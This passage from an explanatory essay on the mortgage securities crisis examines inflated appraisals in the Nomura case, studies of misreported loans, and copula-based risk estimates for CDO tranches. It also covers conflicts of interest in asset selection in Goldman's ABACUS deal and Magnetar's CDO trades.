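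A second expert tested the appraisals with a statistical model that estimated each house's value from recent sales nearby. He found that 208 of 672 appraisals were at least 15.1% too high, and that 184 of these (27% of the total) were not credible on closer review. These errors matter because lenders and rating agencies rely heavily on the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the value of the house. The prospectuses showed no loans with a ratio above 100%, but with the corrected appraisals about 13% were above it. The defendants objected that the expert had built the model himself and that it left out features such as swimming pools and school quality. Cote was not persuaded, partly because the average error in the same appraisals was even larger when measured with four commercial models.

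The defendants challenged the agency's evidence but did not try to prove that the prospectuses were accurate. Cote ordered them to take the tranches back and refund about $806 million. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected their appeal in *Fed. Hous. Fin. Agency v. Nomura Holding Am., Inc.* (2017).

### Loans that were not what the file claimed

Comparing a loan file with the guidelines won't reveal a convincing lie in it. Robertson (2011) proposed a stronger check in *So That's Operational Risk!*, a working paper at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. The reviewer would draw a simple random sample of loans, order new appraisals, and verify each borrower's income, debts and credit score directly. The prospectus would then report the results. The method is standard in auditing, but Robertson acknowledges that it takes a lot of skilled labour.

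Researchers can do something similar for far more loans if another database happens to contain the truth. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2013), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, took what sellers had told investors about each mortgage and compared it with data that a credit bureau had matched to the same loan. Their sample contained 1.9 million loans from 2005 to 2007, according to SLCG Economic Consulting's *Misrepresentation of Asset Quality in RMBS*. They looked for two kinds of false information:

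- **Occupancy.** The seller reported that the borrower lived in the house, but he didn't. People try harder to keep up the payments on their own home than on an investment.
- **Second liens.** The seller reported no second mortgage on the house, but there was one. A borrower with a first mortgage for 80% of the price and a second for the other 20% has no money of his own at stake, even though the first loan looks safe.

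Piskorski and colleagues found at least one of these problems in about one loan in ten. The problems occurred at every reputable firm in the market and had little to do with how the firm paid its managers or how well it managed risk. In the final version of the study, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) found false information about the borrower's equity in 7% to 14% of loans. These loans defaulted 70% more often than similar loans without the problem. The misreporting seems to have happened late in the chain between lender and investor, so a bank that checked the loans when it bought them could still have sold them under a false description.

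The study found no sign that investors paid less for securities with more misreported loans. Prices would look the same whether sellers deceived investors or investors knew about the misreporting and didn't care, so the price evidence can't settle which happened. Deception is the obvious explanation, but *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's blog *Real Estate Research*, argues that any deception had little or no effect on what investors decided to buy, and so probably played no significant part in the crisis.

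The default figures give some support to the Atlanta view. If 7% to 14% of the loans in a pool default 70% more often than their descriptions suggest, the pool has about 5% to 10% more defaults than a trusting buyer would expect. For instance, 21% or 22% of the loans might default instead of 20%. An error of that size can hurt a tranche close to its attachment point, but it can't explain why so many senior tranches failed. But the study measured only problems that a credit bureau's data could reveal. It did not count inflated appraisals or invented incomes, and the Nomura case suggests that inflated appraisals alone were more common than either of the problems it did count.

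The Nomura judgment does not resolve the disagreement either. Nomura and RBS argued that the housing crash, not their false statements, had caused the losses. Under the Securities Act, the seller has to prove that something else caused the loss. Nomura and RBS failed to prove this, but their failure does not establish that the false statements caused the losses.

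## Estimating the risk of a tranche, and of a tranche of tranches

A buyer who has traced the pool's assets and trusts their descriptions still has to estimate how likely losses are to reach the tranche. For CDOs, the standard tool was the Gaussian copula, a statistical model of how strongly borrowers tend to default together. Banks used it to price CDOs, and the three main rating agencies used it to rate them. The simplest version, a one-line formula with one factor, leaves out a lot but shows where the estimates are fragile.

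### One factor that every borrower shares

Suppose every borrower has a score for the next five years and defaults if the score is very low. The score of borrower *i* is

*Y*ᵢ = √*ρ* · *X* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *E*ᵢ

Here *X* is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and *E*ᵢ is the borrower's own luck. *X*, *E*ᵢ and the score all follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(*z*) is the share of the area under that curve to the left of *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If each borrower defaults with probability *p*, the cut-off for the score is Φ⁻¹(*p*), which is −1.645 for *p* = 5%.

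The parameter *ρ* is the correlation between two borrowers' scores. If it is 0, borrowers default independently, and a very large pool has a default rate very close to *p*. If it is 1, either everyone defaults or nobody does. The correlation between the defaults themselves is usually lower than *ρ*. With *p* = 5% and *ρ* = 20%, it is only about 6%, which means that if one borrower defaults, the chance that another given borrower also defaults is about 10% instead of 5%.

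In a large pool, individual luck averages out and the default rate depends only on the economy. With the same *p* and *ρ*, 3.3% of the loans default in an average economy (*X* = 0), 9% if *X* is one standard deviation below average, and 20% if it is two below. The share of defaults exceeds a given level *k* exactly when *X* falls below a certain point. Heitfield (2009), in *The Past as Prologue*, a paper written at the Federal Reserve Board, uses this to derive the chance that it happens:

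Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √(1 − *ρ*) · Φ⁻¹(*k*)) / √*ρ* )

### A senior tranche

In this example, a senior tranche attaches at 12% losses, *p* is still 5%, and *ρ* is still 20%. If lenders recover half of each defaulted loan, the pool loses 12% when 24% of the loans default, so *k* = 24%.

1. Φ⁻¹(24%) is −0.706, and multiplying it by √0.8 gives −0.632.
2. Subtracting that from −1.645 leaves −1.013.
3. Dividing by √0.2 gives −2.27.
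4. Φ(−2.27) is about 1.2%.

So the tranche takes a loss only if the economy is at least 2.27 standard deviations worse than average, which has a 1.2% chance. The table shows how that chance changes with the inputs.

| Chance that a loan defaults | *ρ* = 10% | *ρ* = 20% | *ρ* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| 7.5% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 7.3% | 12.3% |

Doubling the default probability from 5% to 10% makes the senior tranche about six times as likely to lose money. If the recovery rate is 40% instead of 50%, losses reach the tranche when 20% of the pool defaults, and its risk doubles to 2.3%.

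Heitfield's *Parameter Uncertainty and the Credit Risk of Collateralized Debt Obligations* (2008) reports similar results from a more detailed model of 100 bonds, in which recovery rates vary around 45% and interest absorbs some of the losses. The tranche attaching at 12% has a 1.07% chance of default. If the true correlation is 20%, an analyst who assumes 15% would understate the tranche's risk by more than half, and one who assumes 25% would overstate it by 75%. The Basel II international bank capital rules used correlations from 12% to 24% for corporate loans, depending mainly on how likely the borrower was to default. An error of five percentage points is less than half the width of that range.

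### How much history an estimate needs

An analyst would normally estimate *p* from past defaults. But all the loans in a pool share the same economy, so one year of data, even on a million loans, mostly reflects that year's conditions rather than the long-run average. Estimating the average more accurately requires data from more years.

Heitfield measured the problem by simulating 100,000 histories of each length. He made the analyst's job unrealistically easy by assuming that the correlation and the recovery rate were known and that the number of loans was unlimited. The table gives the range of the middle 90% of the estimates.

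| Years of data | Estimated default rate of the loans (true value 10%) | Estimated default rate of a senior tranche (true value 0.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0% to 16.6% | 0.03% to 3.5% |
| 10 | 6.3% to 14.5% | 0.12% to 2.7% |
| 30 | 7.8% to 12.5% | 0.34% to 1.8% |

A competent analyst with five years of data could rate the same tranche almost anywhere between AAA and B, judging by the yearly default rates from Fitch that Coval and colleagues quote. Five years of data on an ordinary loan with the same 0.9% chance of default are about as informative as 30 years of data on the tranche.

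In Heitfield's earlier paper, the analyst also has to estimate the correlation and the recovery rate. Moody's data on corporate bonds went back to 1970, enough for seven separate five-year periods. Heitfield tried 20 periods, or a century of data, with 100 bonds in each. For the tranche with a true default chance of 1.07%, the middle 90% of estimates still ranged from 0.33% to 2.47%. Those estimates used information about companies that had not defaulted, such as their share prices. Without it, the typical error rose from 64% of the true value to 99%.

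Homeowners don't have share prices, and large-scale subprime lending was too recent to have gone through many different economic conditions. A buyer could have had perfect data on every subprime loan ever made without knowing whether the default rate in a bad decade would be 10% or 20%.

### The same default rate with a different pattern

Even a correct default probability would not be enough to price the tranche, because the price also depends on the economic conditions in which defaults happen. Heitfield compared a single loan with several senior tranches, all with about a 0.9% chance of default. In the worst 2% of economic conditions, the loan defaulted 8% of the time, a senior tranche on a pool of 25 loans defaulted 32% of the time, and one on an unlimited pool defaulted 46% of the time.

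The most diversified pool did worst because its senior tranche attaches lower, at 18% rather than 20%. A diversified pool needs less protection to reach the same default probability. Diversification removes the risk of bad luck among individual borrowers, so the remaining risk is almost entirely that of a bad economy, when investors can least afford a loss.

Coval and colleagues compare such tranches to insurance against an economic catastrophe. Investors in senior tranches were in effect selling that insurance, so they should have earned more than holders of corporate bonds with the same rating. They did earn slightly more. In a separate study, Coval and colleagues found that this extra yield was far too small for the risk, although it made the tranches look like a bargain.

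### A CDO-squared built from 40 tranches

Suppose a CDO-squared buys 40 tranches from 40 different pools. Each tranche attaches at 6% losses, which a pool reaches when 12% of its loans default with 50% recovery. With *p* = 5% and *ρ* = 20%, the formula gives each tranche a 9.2% chance of taking a loss. The senior holders of the CDO-squared can withstand losses on a few tranches, but not on ten or more at once.

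If the 40 pools are independent, the average number of tranches with losses is 3.7, and the chance of ten or more is about 0.3%. If the same factor *X* drives all the pools, their losses all pass 6% together, and the chance of ten or more is 9.2%, the same as the chance of a loss on a single tranche. The second chance is over 30 times the first, although the loans and pools are the same in both cases. An analyst can't tell which case applies by studying any one pool.

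Real pools are between these extremes, but the risk need not be between 0.3% and 9%. Suppose each pool has its own factor, and the factors of any two pools have the correlation in the left column below.

| Correlation between the pools' factors | Chance that ten or more of the 40 tranches take losses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 25% | 9% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 100% | 9% |

Even a correlation of 10% raises the risk more than tenfold. At 25%, the risk is already as high as with complete dependence, although the scores of two borrowers in different pools then have a correlation of only 5%, compared with 20% for two in the same pool. At 50% it is higher still, because a moderate downturn can push ten or fifteen pools past the limit without affecting the others. (Complete dependence is still worse for the most senior holders, since all 40 tranches then take losses together.)

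An evaluator would therefore need strong evidence that the pools were nearly independent. Several features of the actual products pointed the other way.

The inner tranches of a CDO-squared were thin. When a tranche that covers losses from 6% to 12% takes any loss, it loses 42% of its value on average and all of it 13% of the time. A tranche that covers only 6% to 7% loses 84% on average and all of it 70% of the time. If one factor drives all the pools, a CDO-squared made of the thinner tranches goes from undamaged to worthless as pool losses rise from 6% to 7%. Attaching its senior tranche at 25% adds little protection, because that tranche starts losing money when pool losses reach 6.25%. The chance of that is 8.4%, while the chance that the inner tranches lose money is 9.2%.

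CDOs also held many of the same assets, so one bad bond could cause losses in several of them at once. Cordell and colleagues found that 5,496 BBB-rated subprime bonds appeared in CDOs 36,901 times, either directly or through credit default swaps, an average of almost seven times per bond.

Loans concentrated in one region are likely to default together, which raises the correlation within a pool, and also between pools if several have the same concentration. Coval and colleagues point to such overlaps in where and when lenders had made the loans. But Cordell and colleagues argue that the pools were alike for the opposite reason. The agencies gave better ratings to pools with loans from all over the country, so most pools had a similar national mix. If Citigroup's pools had contained only loans from the Northeast and Lehman's only loans from California, a CDO could have reduced its risk by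 combining them. Combining two national mixes added no further regional diversification, and the CDO still carried the risk of a national fall in house prices.

All of this applies to an ordinary CDO of mortgage tranches too, since it is also a tranche of tranches.

### How ratings react to small errors

Coval and colleagues simulated a CDO-squared of this kind. They started with 40 pools of 100 bonds and gave each bond a 5% chance of default over five years and a 50% recovery rate. They divided each pool into a junior tranche for the first 6% of losses, a middle tranche for losses from 6% to 12%, and a senior tranche for the rest. Then they combined the 40 middle tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it at the same points. They set the correlation at 20% within each pool and at zero between pools. They assigned ratings by comparing the simulated default rates with Fitch's historical rates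 for corporate bonds.

The middle tranches of the CDOs were rated BBB−, the lowest investment grade. When these tranches were combined, 94% of them became AAA. The next table shows how the ratings change if one input differs from its assumed value. The table omits plus and minus signs.

| Tranche | Baseline | Correlation 40% | Correlation 60% | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Default probability 12.5% |
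|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, middle | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC | CC |
| CDO, senior | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A | BBB |
| CDO-squared, middle | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

An increase in the default probability from 5% to 7.5% lowers the rating of the bonds by only two steps, but it takes the middle tranche of the CDO-squared from AAA to the edge of junk. At a default probability of 10%, that tranche loses half its expected payoff. The senior tranche of the ordinary CDO drops to an A rating at 10%, but its expected payoff falls by only 0.01%, because the losses that reach it are rare and usually small.

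The baseline probabilities are lower than the formula gives: in the simulation, the middle tranche of a CDO takes losses 2.07% of the time, not 9%. The published figures fit a correlation of 4%, which is 0.20 squared, so Coval and colleagues seem to have used 0.20 as the weight on the shared factor (√*ρ* in the formula) instead of as the correlation itself. On that reading, the columns for 40% and 60% correspond to *ρ* = 16% and 36%. With a true *ρ* of 20%, the senior tranche would have had a 1.2% chance of loss, compared with the roughly 0.1% over five years that their scale allows for AAA. The middle tranche would have been junk from the start. The conclusion that small errors matter more at each layer doesn't depend on this discrepancy.

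In the table, the senior tranche of the CDO-squared almost never takes losses, but only because the pools remain independent of one another in every column. If a single factor drove all the pools, with *ρ* at 20%, this tranche would take losses about 7% of the time and deserve a junk rating.

### What the CDOs lost

Cordell and colleagues estimated the total loss on CDOs of asset-backed securities at 65%. By their estimates, senior AAA tranches lost 55% on average. Junior AAA tranches, which ranked just below them, lost 80%, and at least half of them lost everything. Lower-rated tranches lost more than 90% on average. According to the Fitch figures in Coval and colleagues' paper, an AAA corporate bond has a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years, and a BBB bond has a 3.74% chance.

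The attachment points help to explain the scale of the failure. On average, the AAA tranches of subprime mortgage pools attached at 23% losses, and the junior AAA tranches of CDOs holding mostly BBB mortgage tranches attached at 25%. These similar figures don't imply similar safety, because the 23% refers to losses on mortgages, while the 25% refers to losses on BBB tranches that would be worthless once mortgage losses reached about 8%. In early 2007, most forecasts of subprime losses were between 3% and 5%. Mortgage losses would have had to reach five to eight times the forecast to touch the AAA mortgage tranches, but only 1.5 to 2.5 times to make these CDOs worthless.

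The copula formula shows what an analyst could have concluded from those forecasts. Suppose the expected loss is 4% and the recovery rate is 50%, so that 8% of the loans default on average. The chance that losses exceed 8% and wipe out the BBB tranches is then 12% if *ρ* = 20%, and 2.6% if *ρ* = 5%. The right correlation for subprime mortgages was uncertain, but both probabilities are far too high to justify an AAA rating for a CDO full of similar BBB tranches.

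### Wrong inputs or a fragile structure

Some researchers blame the losses mostly on bad inputs, especially the poor quality of later mortgages. Anna Katherine Barnett-Hart studied 735 CDOs and, according to her abstract as reproduced by HousingWire, found that the main cause of the losses was low-quality mortgage assets from 2006 and 2007. Cordell and colleagues found a similar pattern. CDOs issued between 1999 and 2003 lost 20% to 29%, those from 2004 lost 44%, and those from 2007 lost 84%. In a regression controlling for asset type and deal structure, losses on CDOs from 2007 were still 47 percentage points higher than on those from 1999 and 2000. On this view, the methods used for CDOs stayed the same, and they failed when people applied them to worse loans with optimistic forecasts of house prices.

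Several warnings before the crisis were about these inputs. In April 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers wrote that new BBB subprime tranches were at risk of a downgrade if growth in house prices merely slowed to 5%. They estimated that the protection on these tranches was adequate if house prices rose by 5% to 8% a year for the life of the deal. In March 2007, the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch about its model for subprime securities. According to the firm's chief executive, whom Coval and colleagues quote, Fitch said that the model assumed steadily rising house prices and would break down completely if they fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period.

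Other warnings were more general. As Heitfield notes, researchers had documented that the Gaussian copula tends to understate extreme losses, and by 2001 some had proposed versions that assigned those losses a higher probability. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned that pay in the financial industry encouraged firms to take on remote but severe risks. None of these warnings was specifically about models of CDO-squareds, but anyone who believed Lehman's warning about BBB mortgage tranches had reason to doubt every CDO that held them.

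Cordell and colleagues go further and argue that the information needed to value the CDOs was public and that their losses could have been calculated at any time. Their work shows that the assets could be traced, but they valued the remaining assets at market prices from after the crash, so it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the losses. They also mention an estimate from early 2008 by Laurie Goodman and other specialists, who similarly worked up from the underlying assets. Even with good data and the crisis already under way, the specialists put losses on senior AAA tranches of mezzanine CDOs (those with mostly BBB assets) from 2006 and 2007 at 43%, far below the figure of over 70% in Cordell and colleagues' data.

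A different criticism is that the model itself was wrong. Luo, Tang and Wang (2008), in *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing*, argue that CDO evaluators severely underestimated extreme losses. They simulated a model in which an unobserved common factor can make many borrowers default together. This explains why an analyst with the right average default rate might still have misjudged the risk. But the criticism matters less for the mortgage CDOs than it may seem, since the simple copula already gave alarming results at a correlation of 20%.

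Bad inputs can explain why later deals did worse than earlier ones, but not why CDOs did so much worse than the mortgage securities they were built from. By early 2009, according to Heitfield, Standard & Poor's had downgraded $660 billion of the $2.5 trillion of AAA mortgage tranches issued from 2005 to 2007, or 27%. With CDOs and some similar vehicles included, it had downgraded $1 trillion out of $2.9 trillion. The difference implies that it had downgraded roughly 85% of the added securities. Both groups depended on the same housing market and many of the same loans, so the gap came from the structure of the CDOs, as Coval and colleagues' argument predicts.

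Cordell and colleagues' regression also suggests that a CDO's structure affected its losses. Each extra dollar of CDO tranches in a CDO's pool was associated with 32 cents more in losses, twice as much as an extra dollar of subprime mortgage tranches. Deals with more assets also did worse. Once the regression controlled for the pool's contents, however, being classified as a CDO-squared made no significant difference.

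The two explanations overlap in the correlation between pools. The agencies' estimate of this input was far too low, so the critics of the inputs are right in that sense. But a buyer of an ordinary mortgage tranche doesn't need to know the correlation. It matters only when someone combines tranches of many pools into a new pool, and then it matters more than almost anything the buyer can learn by checking loans. Estimating it requires data on many pools through several severe housing downturns, which subprime lending didn't have.

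## Asking who chose the assets

An analyst who estimates a default rate from past data assumes that the pool's assets resemble those in the data. The assumption fails if someone picked the assets because they were likely to default. A perfect estimate of the default rate for the average BBB bond of 2006 would then be too low for the pool.

The danger is greatest in synthetic CDOs, because any number of them can reference the same bond. Suppose a market has 1,000 bonds, 100 of them weak, and ten CDOs are each based on 100 bonds. If the CDOs buy all the bonds in the market, they hold an average of ten weak ones each, but if they are synthetic, all ten can reference the same 100 weak bonds.

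It also matters whether the party betting against the bonds helped to choose them. A hedge fund that bets against bonds it did not help to choose may just be pessimistic about housing, and the buyer can disagree. If the fund helped to choose them, it is also using its knowledge of the individual bonds against the buyer.

### ABACUS 2007-AC1

The best-documented case is a synthetic CDO that Goldman Sachs sold in 2007. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Goldman and one of its employees, Fabrice Tourre, over it. The SEC's complaint (2010) quotes many internal emails, but it is one side's account, and Goldman settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

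The deal began with Paulson & Co., a hedge fund that expected BBB subprime bonds to fail. It picked more than 100 of them, favoring those backed by pools with many adjustable-rate loans, borrowers with low credit scores, and houses in states where prices had recently soared, such as Florida and Nevada. It asked Goldman to help it bet against them.

Goldman needed someone with a good name to select the portfolio. IKB, a German bank and a likely buyer, had said in late 2006 that it was no longer comfortable with CDOs that lacked an independent manager. Goldman approached ACA Management, which had already closed 22 CDOs. The selection took seven weeks:

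- On January 9, 2007, Goldman sent ACA a list of 123 bonds under the subject line "Paulson Portfolio". ACA found that it had already bought 62 of them for itself or its deals.
- On January 22, ACA proposed 86 bonds, of which 55 came from Paulson's list.
- On February 2, after a meeting with Paulson and Tourre, ACA sent out a list of 82 bonds that it and Paulson agreed on, plus 21 possible replacements.
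- On February 5, Paulson struck out eight of ACA's bonds. Someone at ACA asked why Paulson had "kicked out all the Wells [Fargo] deals". Wells Fargo had a reputation as one of the better subprime lenders. ACA accepted the changes anyway.
- On about February 26, the two firms settled on 90 bonds.

ACA turned down more than half of the bonds Paulson first proposed, so it exercised some judgment of its own. But Paulson also had a say over each bond, and used it to remove some of the stronger ones.

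According to the SEC, ACA thought Paulson wanted the bonds to do well because it was going to buy the junior tranche. Tourre had sent ACA a summary that mentioned a "pre-committed first loss" of 0% to 9%, and ACA's approval memo called Paulson "the hedge fund equity investor" (equity is another name for the junior tranche). Goldman denied telling ACA that Paulson would buy this tranche. The Faculty Lounge's *The Goldman Earnings Call, Part 2* (2010) cites press reports that a former Paulson executive had told ACA about the planned bet. If those reports are right, ACA looks worse, but IKB's position is the same because nobody told IKB about the bet.

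The term sheet, the 65-page sales presentation and the 178-page offering memorandum all named ACA as the selector and left out Paulson. The presentation had 28 pages about ACA and said the selector had an "alignment of economic interest" with investors. An internal Goldman memo described the bank as "effectively working an order for Paulson".

The deal closed on April 26, 2007. Within six months, the rating agencies had downgraded 83% of the bonds and put the rest on watch for a downgrade. By the end of January 2008 they had downgraded 99%.

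| Party | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IKB | Bought $150 million of AAA notes | Lost almost all of it |
| ACA's parent company | Insured the $909 million super-senior tranche for about 0.5% a year | Unwound its swaps in early 2008, in severe financial difficulty |
| ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank | Agreed to pay if ACA's parent could not, for about 0.17% a year | Its new owner, RBS, paid Goldman $841 million to get out |
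| Goldman | Earned a $15 million fee and kept some of the risk | Lost more than $90 million, by its own account |
| Paulson | Bought protection through Goldman | Gained about $1 billion |

ABN AMRO's fee came to about $1.5 million a year, so RBS's payment was equal to more than 500 years of fees.

Goldman settled in July 2010 for $550 million. The SEC's *Goldman, Sachs & Co. and Fabrice Tourre* (2010) reports that $250 million was for investors and the rest for the US Treasury. Goldman acknowledged that "it was a mistake" for its marketing documents to say that ACA had selected the portfolio without disclosing Paulson's role and opposing interests. It did not concede that it had misled ACA.

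### What the buyers could have worked out

On the day of the complaint, Goldman Sachs (2010) replied that IKB and ACA were among the most sophisticated mortgage investors in the world. The documents named every bond, and each bond's prospectus described the mortgages behind it. The buyers knew that a synthetic CDO always has someone on the other side. ACA had $951 million at stake, so it had every reason to choose the bonds well.

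Paulson's criteria were visible in ordinary loan data, and a buyer could have compared the 90 bonds with other BBB bonds from 2006. The average credit score of 90 bonds drawn at random will be within about 0.2 standard deviations of the market average 95% of the time, so even a modest tilt toward weaker borrowers would have stood out.

But a manager who believed in the housing market might have chosen the same bonds, because riskier bonds pay more. The buyer had only the final list, so he couldn't see which bonds Paulson had removed from earlier drafts. The names on the list wouldn't have revealed Paulson's role either, since ACA had bought half of the bonds on Paulson's original list before it heard of the deal.

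In any case, IKB did not rely on inference. It wanted an independent selector, and the documents assured it that it had one.

The offering documents did contain a general warning. Retirement Income Journal's *What the ABACUS 2007-AC1 Offering Circular Says* quotes a passage stating that Goldman could hold long or short positions in the assets and "may have potential conflicts of interest". This warning would have been just as true without Paulson's involvement, so it couldn't have helped a buyer distinguish ABACUS from any other Goldman deal.

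Goldman also argued that a market maker doesn't tell one client who the other is. Interfluidity's *A knife fight is not a mediation* answers that Goldman was setting up a new company and underwriting its securities, not matching two traders, so it had to give buyers the information they needed to judge those securities. IKB needed to know that someone betting against the bonds had helped to choose them, even if it wasn't told that this was Paulson.

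The most interesting defense is that the selection made no difference. The Faculty Lounge's *The Goldman Earnings Call, Part 1* (2010) quotes Goldman's lawyer telling analysts, "I believe it didn't matter what was selected here", because BBB bonds from 2006 had all done about equally badly. This is probably close to the truth about the outcome, but the buyers had to decide in early 2007, before the outcome was known. Suppose that in a mild downturn, 20% of all BBB bonds would have failed, compared with 50% of those picked by a skilled pessimist. In a crash, nearly all would have failed either way. Anyone who thought a mild downturn was possible should then have paid less for the pessimist's selection. Paulson spent weeks negotiating over individual bonds, so it evidently thought the choice mattered.

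### Magnetar and the junior tranche

According to the SEC, ACA mistakenly believed that Paulson would hold the junior tranche. Even if he had, this would not have shown that he wanted the bonds to do well. Buyers usually take an investment in the junior tranche as a sign of confidence in the pool, because its holder loses money first, but they can't do so if the holder has also bet against the tranches above it.

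Magnetar, a hedge fund near Chicago, did this. ProPublica's *The Magnetar Trade* reports that it bought the junior tranches of 30 mostly synthetic CDOs between spring 2006 and summer 2007, while buying protection on other tranches of some of these CDOs and of similar ones. Columbia Journalism Review cites a chart showing that Magnetar sponsored $20.2 billion of the $33 billion of CDOs created from September to November 2006 that held mostly BBB mortgage tranches.

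A hypothetical $1 billion CDO shows how the trade worked. The fund spends $50 million on the junior tranche, which pays 20% a year, the top of the range ProPublica gives. It also buys protection on $500 million of senior tranches at 1% a year. The table shows the fund's position after two years, assuming any losses arrive at the end.

| What happens to the CDO | Junior tranche | Swaps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
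| No losses | +$20 million | −$10 million | +$10 million |
| The junior tranche is worthless, the senior ones are intact | −$30 million | −$10 million | −$40 million |
| All tranches are worthless | −$30 million | +$490 million | +$460 million |

The fund loses only in the middle case, so it wants assets that will either all hold up or all fail together. Magnetar called its strategy "market neutral". Naked Capitalism's *Doth Magnetar Speak With Forked Tongue?* (2010) objects that this means only that the trade makes money whichever way the market goes. In the example, the fund still gains 46 times as much from a collapse as from calm.

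Magnetar also wanted CDOs without the usual triggers, the clauses that cut off cash to the junior tranche when the pool deteriorates. Without them, cash from the junior tranche covered the cost of the swaps for longer.

Junior investors were hard to find, so banks gave them a say in the design of a deal. Several people who worked on the CDOs told ProPublica that Magnetar used this influence to push for riskier bonds. In an email about a planned CDO called Hydrus, a Magnetar executive complained of a "strangely low spread target", meaning that the bonds would yield too little. The manager refused to pursue higher yields, and the deal fell through, partly because of this pressure. Magnetar says that it never selected the assets, that most of its swaps were on CDOs it did not own, and that it was "net long" on the ones it did own. ProPublica found nothing illegal in what Magnetar did.

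In a business-school case, Stowell and Carlson give a more flattering explanation. They say Magnetar made over $1 billion by noticing that junior tranches were cheap compared with protection on the safer ones. That could be right, and the trade could have made money without Magnetar having any influence over the assets. But even on this account, Magnetar bought the junior tranche as part of a larger trade, so other buyers could not take the purchase as a sign that Magnetar had confidence in the deal.

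In a $1.1 billion CDO called Squared, Magnetar agreed to buy $10 million of the junior tranche and made about $290 million from its bet against the deal, according to ProPublica's sources. The pool included tranches from at least five other Magnetar CDOs and one of Goldman's ABACUS deals. JPMorgan, which had arranged Squared and kept the senior tranches, lost about $880 million. It later paid $154 million to settle SEC charges that it had not told investors about Magnetar's role.

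Magnetar also had a way to shed the risk without swaps. In March 2007 it repackaged $902 million of risky tranches from 18 of its CDOs into a new one, Tigris, and borrowed $450 million against it from the Japanese bank Mizuho. The loan had no security except Tigris, so when Tigris collapsed, Magnetar walked away from the loan and Mizuho took the loss.

Underwriters could send the same false signal. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 US Senate subcommittee report, describes three other CDOs for which Goldman told investors that its interests matched theirs, or advertised that it was keeping part of the junior tranche. Goldman did not disclose that it had bet even more against each deal. A rule that makes sellers retain some risk therefore achieves little unless it also stops them from hedging that risk.

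### Whether the Magnetar deals did worse

ProPublica commissioned PF2 Securities Evaluations, a firm that values CDOs, to compare the Magnetar deals with similar CDOs. By the end of 2008, 96% of the Magnetar deals were in default, compared with 68% of the similar CDOs. ProPublica had identified 26 Magnetar deals, so 96% is 25 of them. If each had independently had a 68% chance of default, the probability of 25 or more defaulting would have been about 1 in 1,700.

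However, many of the same assets appeared in several Magnetar CDOs, so the 26 deals were not independent and provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Magnetar objected that defaults don't necessarily reflect the quality of the assets. This is a reasonable objection, because a CDO without triggers leaves less cash for senior holders even if its assets are no worse. In its own analysis, Magnetar found that its CDOs had done better than "like securities".

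The peer-reviewed study *Hedge funds, CDOs and the financial crisis* (Mählmann, 2013) found several pieces of evidence that tranches of Magnetar's CDOs were overly risky. But at least to some extent, investors seem to have demanded higher yields on these tranches and rating agencies seem to have rated them more strictly, so the market had apparently noticed part of the extra risk.

It is fairly well established that these deals were riskier than others. The evidence that Magnetar's influence over the assets made them riskier is weaker, and comes mostly from interviews and emails. Magnetar's first CDO, Orion, offers some support. Its manager refused the riskier bonds, according to someone involved, and Orion did better than all the later deals and never defaulted. But Orion was also the oldest deal, and older mortgages generally did better.

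### What a buyer should ask

| Question | Was the answer in the documents? |
|---|---|
| Which assets are in the pool? | Yes, for ABACUS, bond by bond |
| Does the junior tranche still get cash when the pool deteriorates? | Yes, in the waterfall |
| Do other deals name the same assets? | Only if the buyer compared their lists |
| Who proposed the assets, and who could remove them? | The ABACUS documents were misleading |
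| Which assets did the selectors reject? | No |
| Does anyone who influenced the choice gain if the assets fail? | No |
| Has the holder of the junior tranche hedged it or borrowed against it? | No |

Sources outside the documents, such as the trade press, could sometimes help. GlobalCapital's *Ill. Fund Swallows Big Chunk Of Synthetic ABS* reported, while Magnetar was still buying, that it was taking the junior slices of billion-dollar CDOs named after constellations. An attentive buyer could have recognized such a deal by its name, but the swaps were private.

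Naming a manager doesn't fully answer the question either. *The Front Men of Wall Street* describes an accusation, central to several SEC cases and lawsuits, that banks gave managers work in return for filling their CDOs with low-quality bonds the banks couldn't sell. The buyer should therefore ask how much of the manager's business comes from the bank that arranged the deal.

If the documents leave questions open, a buyer can ask the underwriter to state in writing that nobody who influenced the selection will profit if the assets fail. This request would have forced Goldman to reveal Paulson's role, refuse, or sign a false statement. It works less well against a fund like Magnetar, which could buy its protection from a different bank without the underwriter knowing. The buyer then needs the same statement from the fund itself.

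## Testing a set of pools for tampering

A buyer who can't find out who chose the assets, or who doubts the answer, can still search the pools for signs that the seller concentrated his bad assets in a few of them. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, by Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge, concludes that a buyer with unlimited computing power could detect this if every pool were public and the buyer's model of defaults had no errors, but that a real buyer probably couldn't even then.

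### Why pooling and tranching should help

The study challenges a standard economic argument for securitization. DeMarzo (1997), in *The Pooling and Tranching of Securities*, considers a seller who needs cash and knows more than the buyers about each of his assets. The seller can know more even if all the loan data are public, because firms value loans with private models. In auction data that DeMarzo cites, the winning bid for mortgage securities averaged over 17% above the median bid, though all the bidders were sophisticated.

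Such a seller can signal that an asset is good by keeping part of it. At any given price, the owner of a good asset is less eager to sell than the owner of a bad one, so buyers pay more per share when the seller offers fewer shares. Pooling alone then makes the seller worse off, because he wants to sell most of his bad assets and keep more of his good ones, but in a pool he must sell the same fraction of each.

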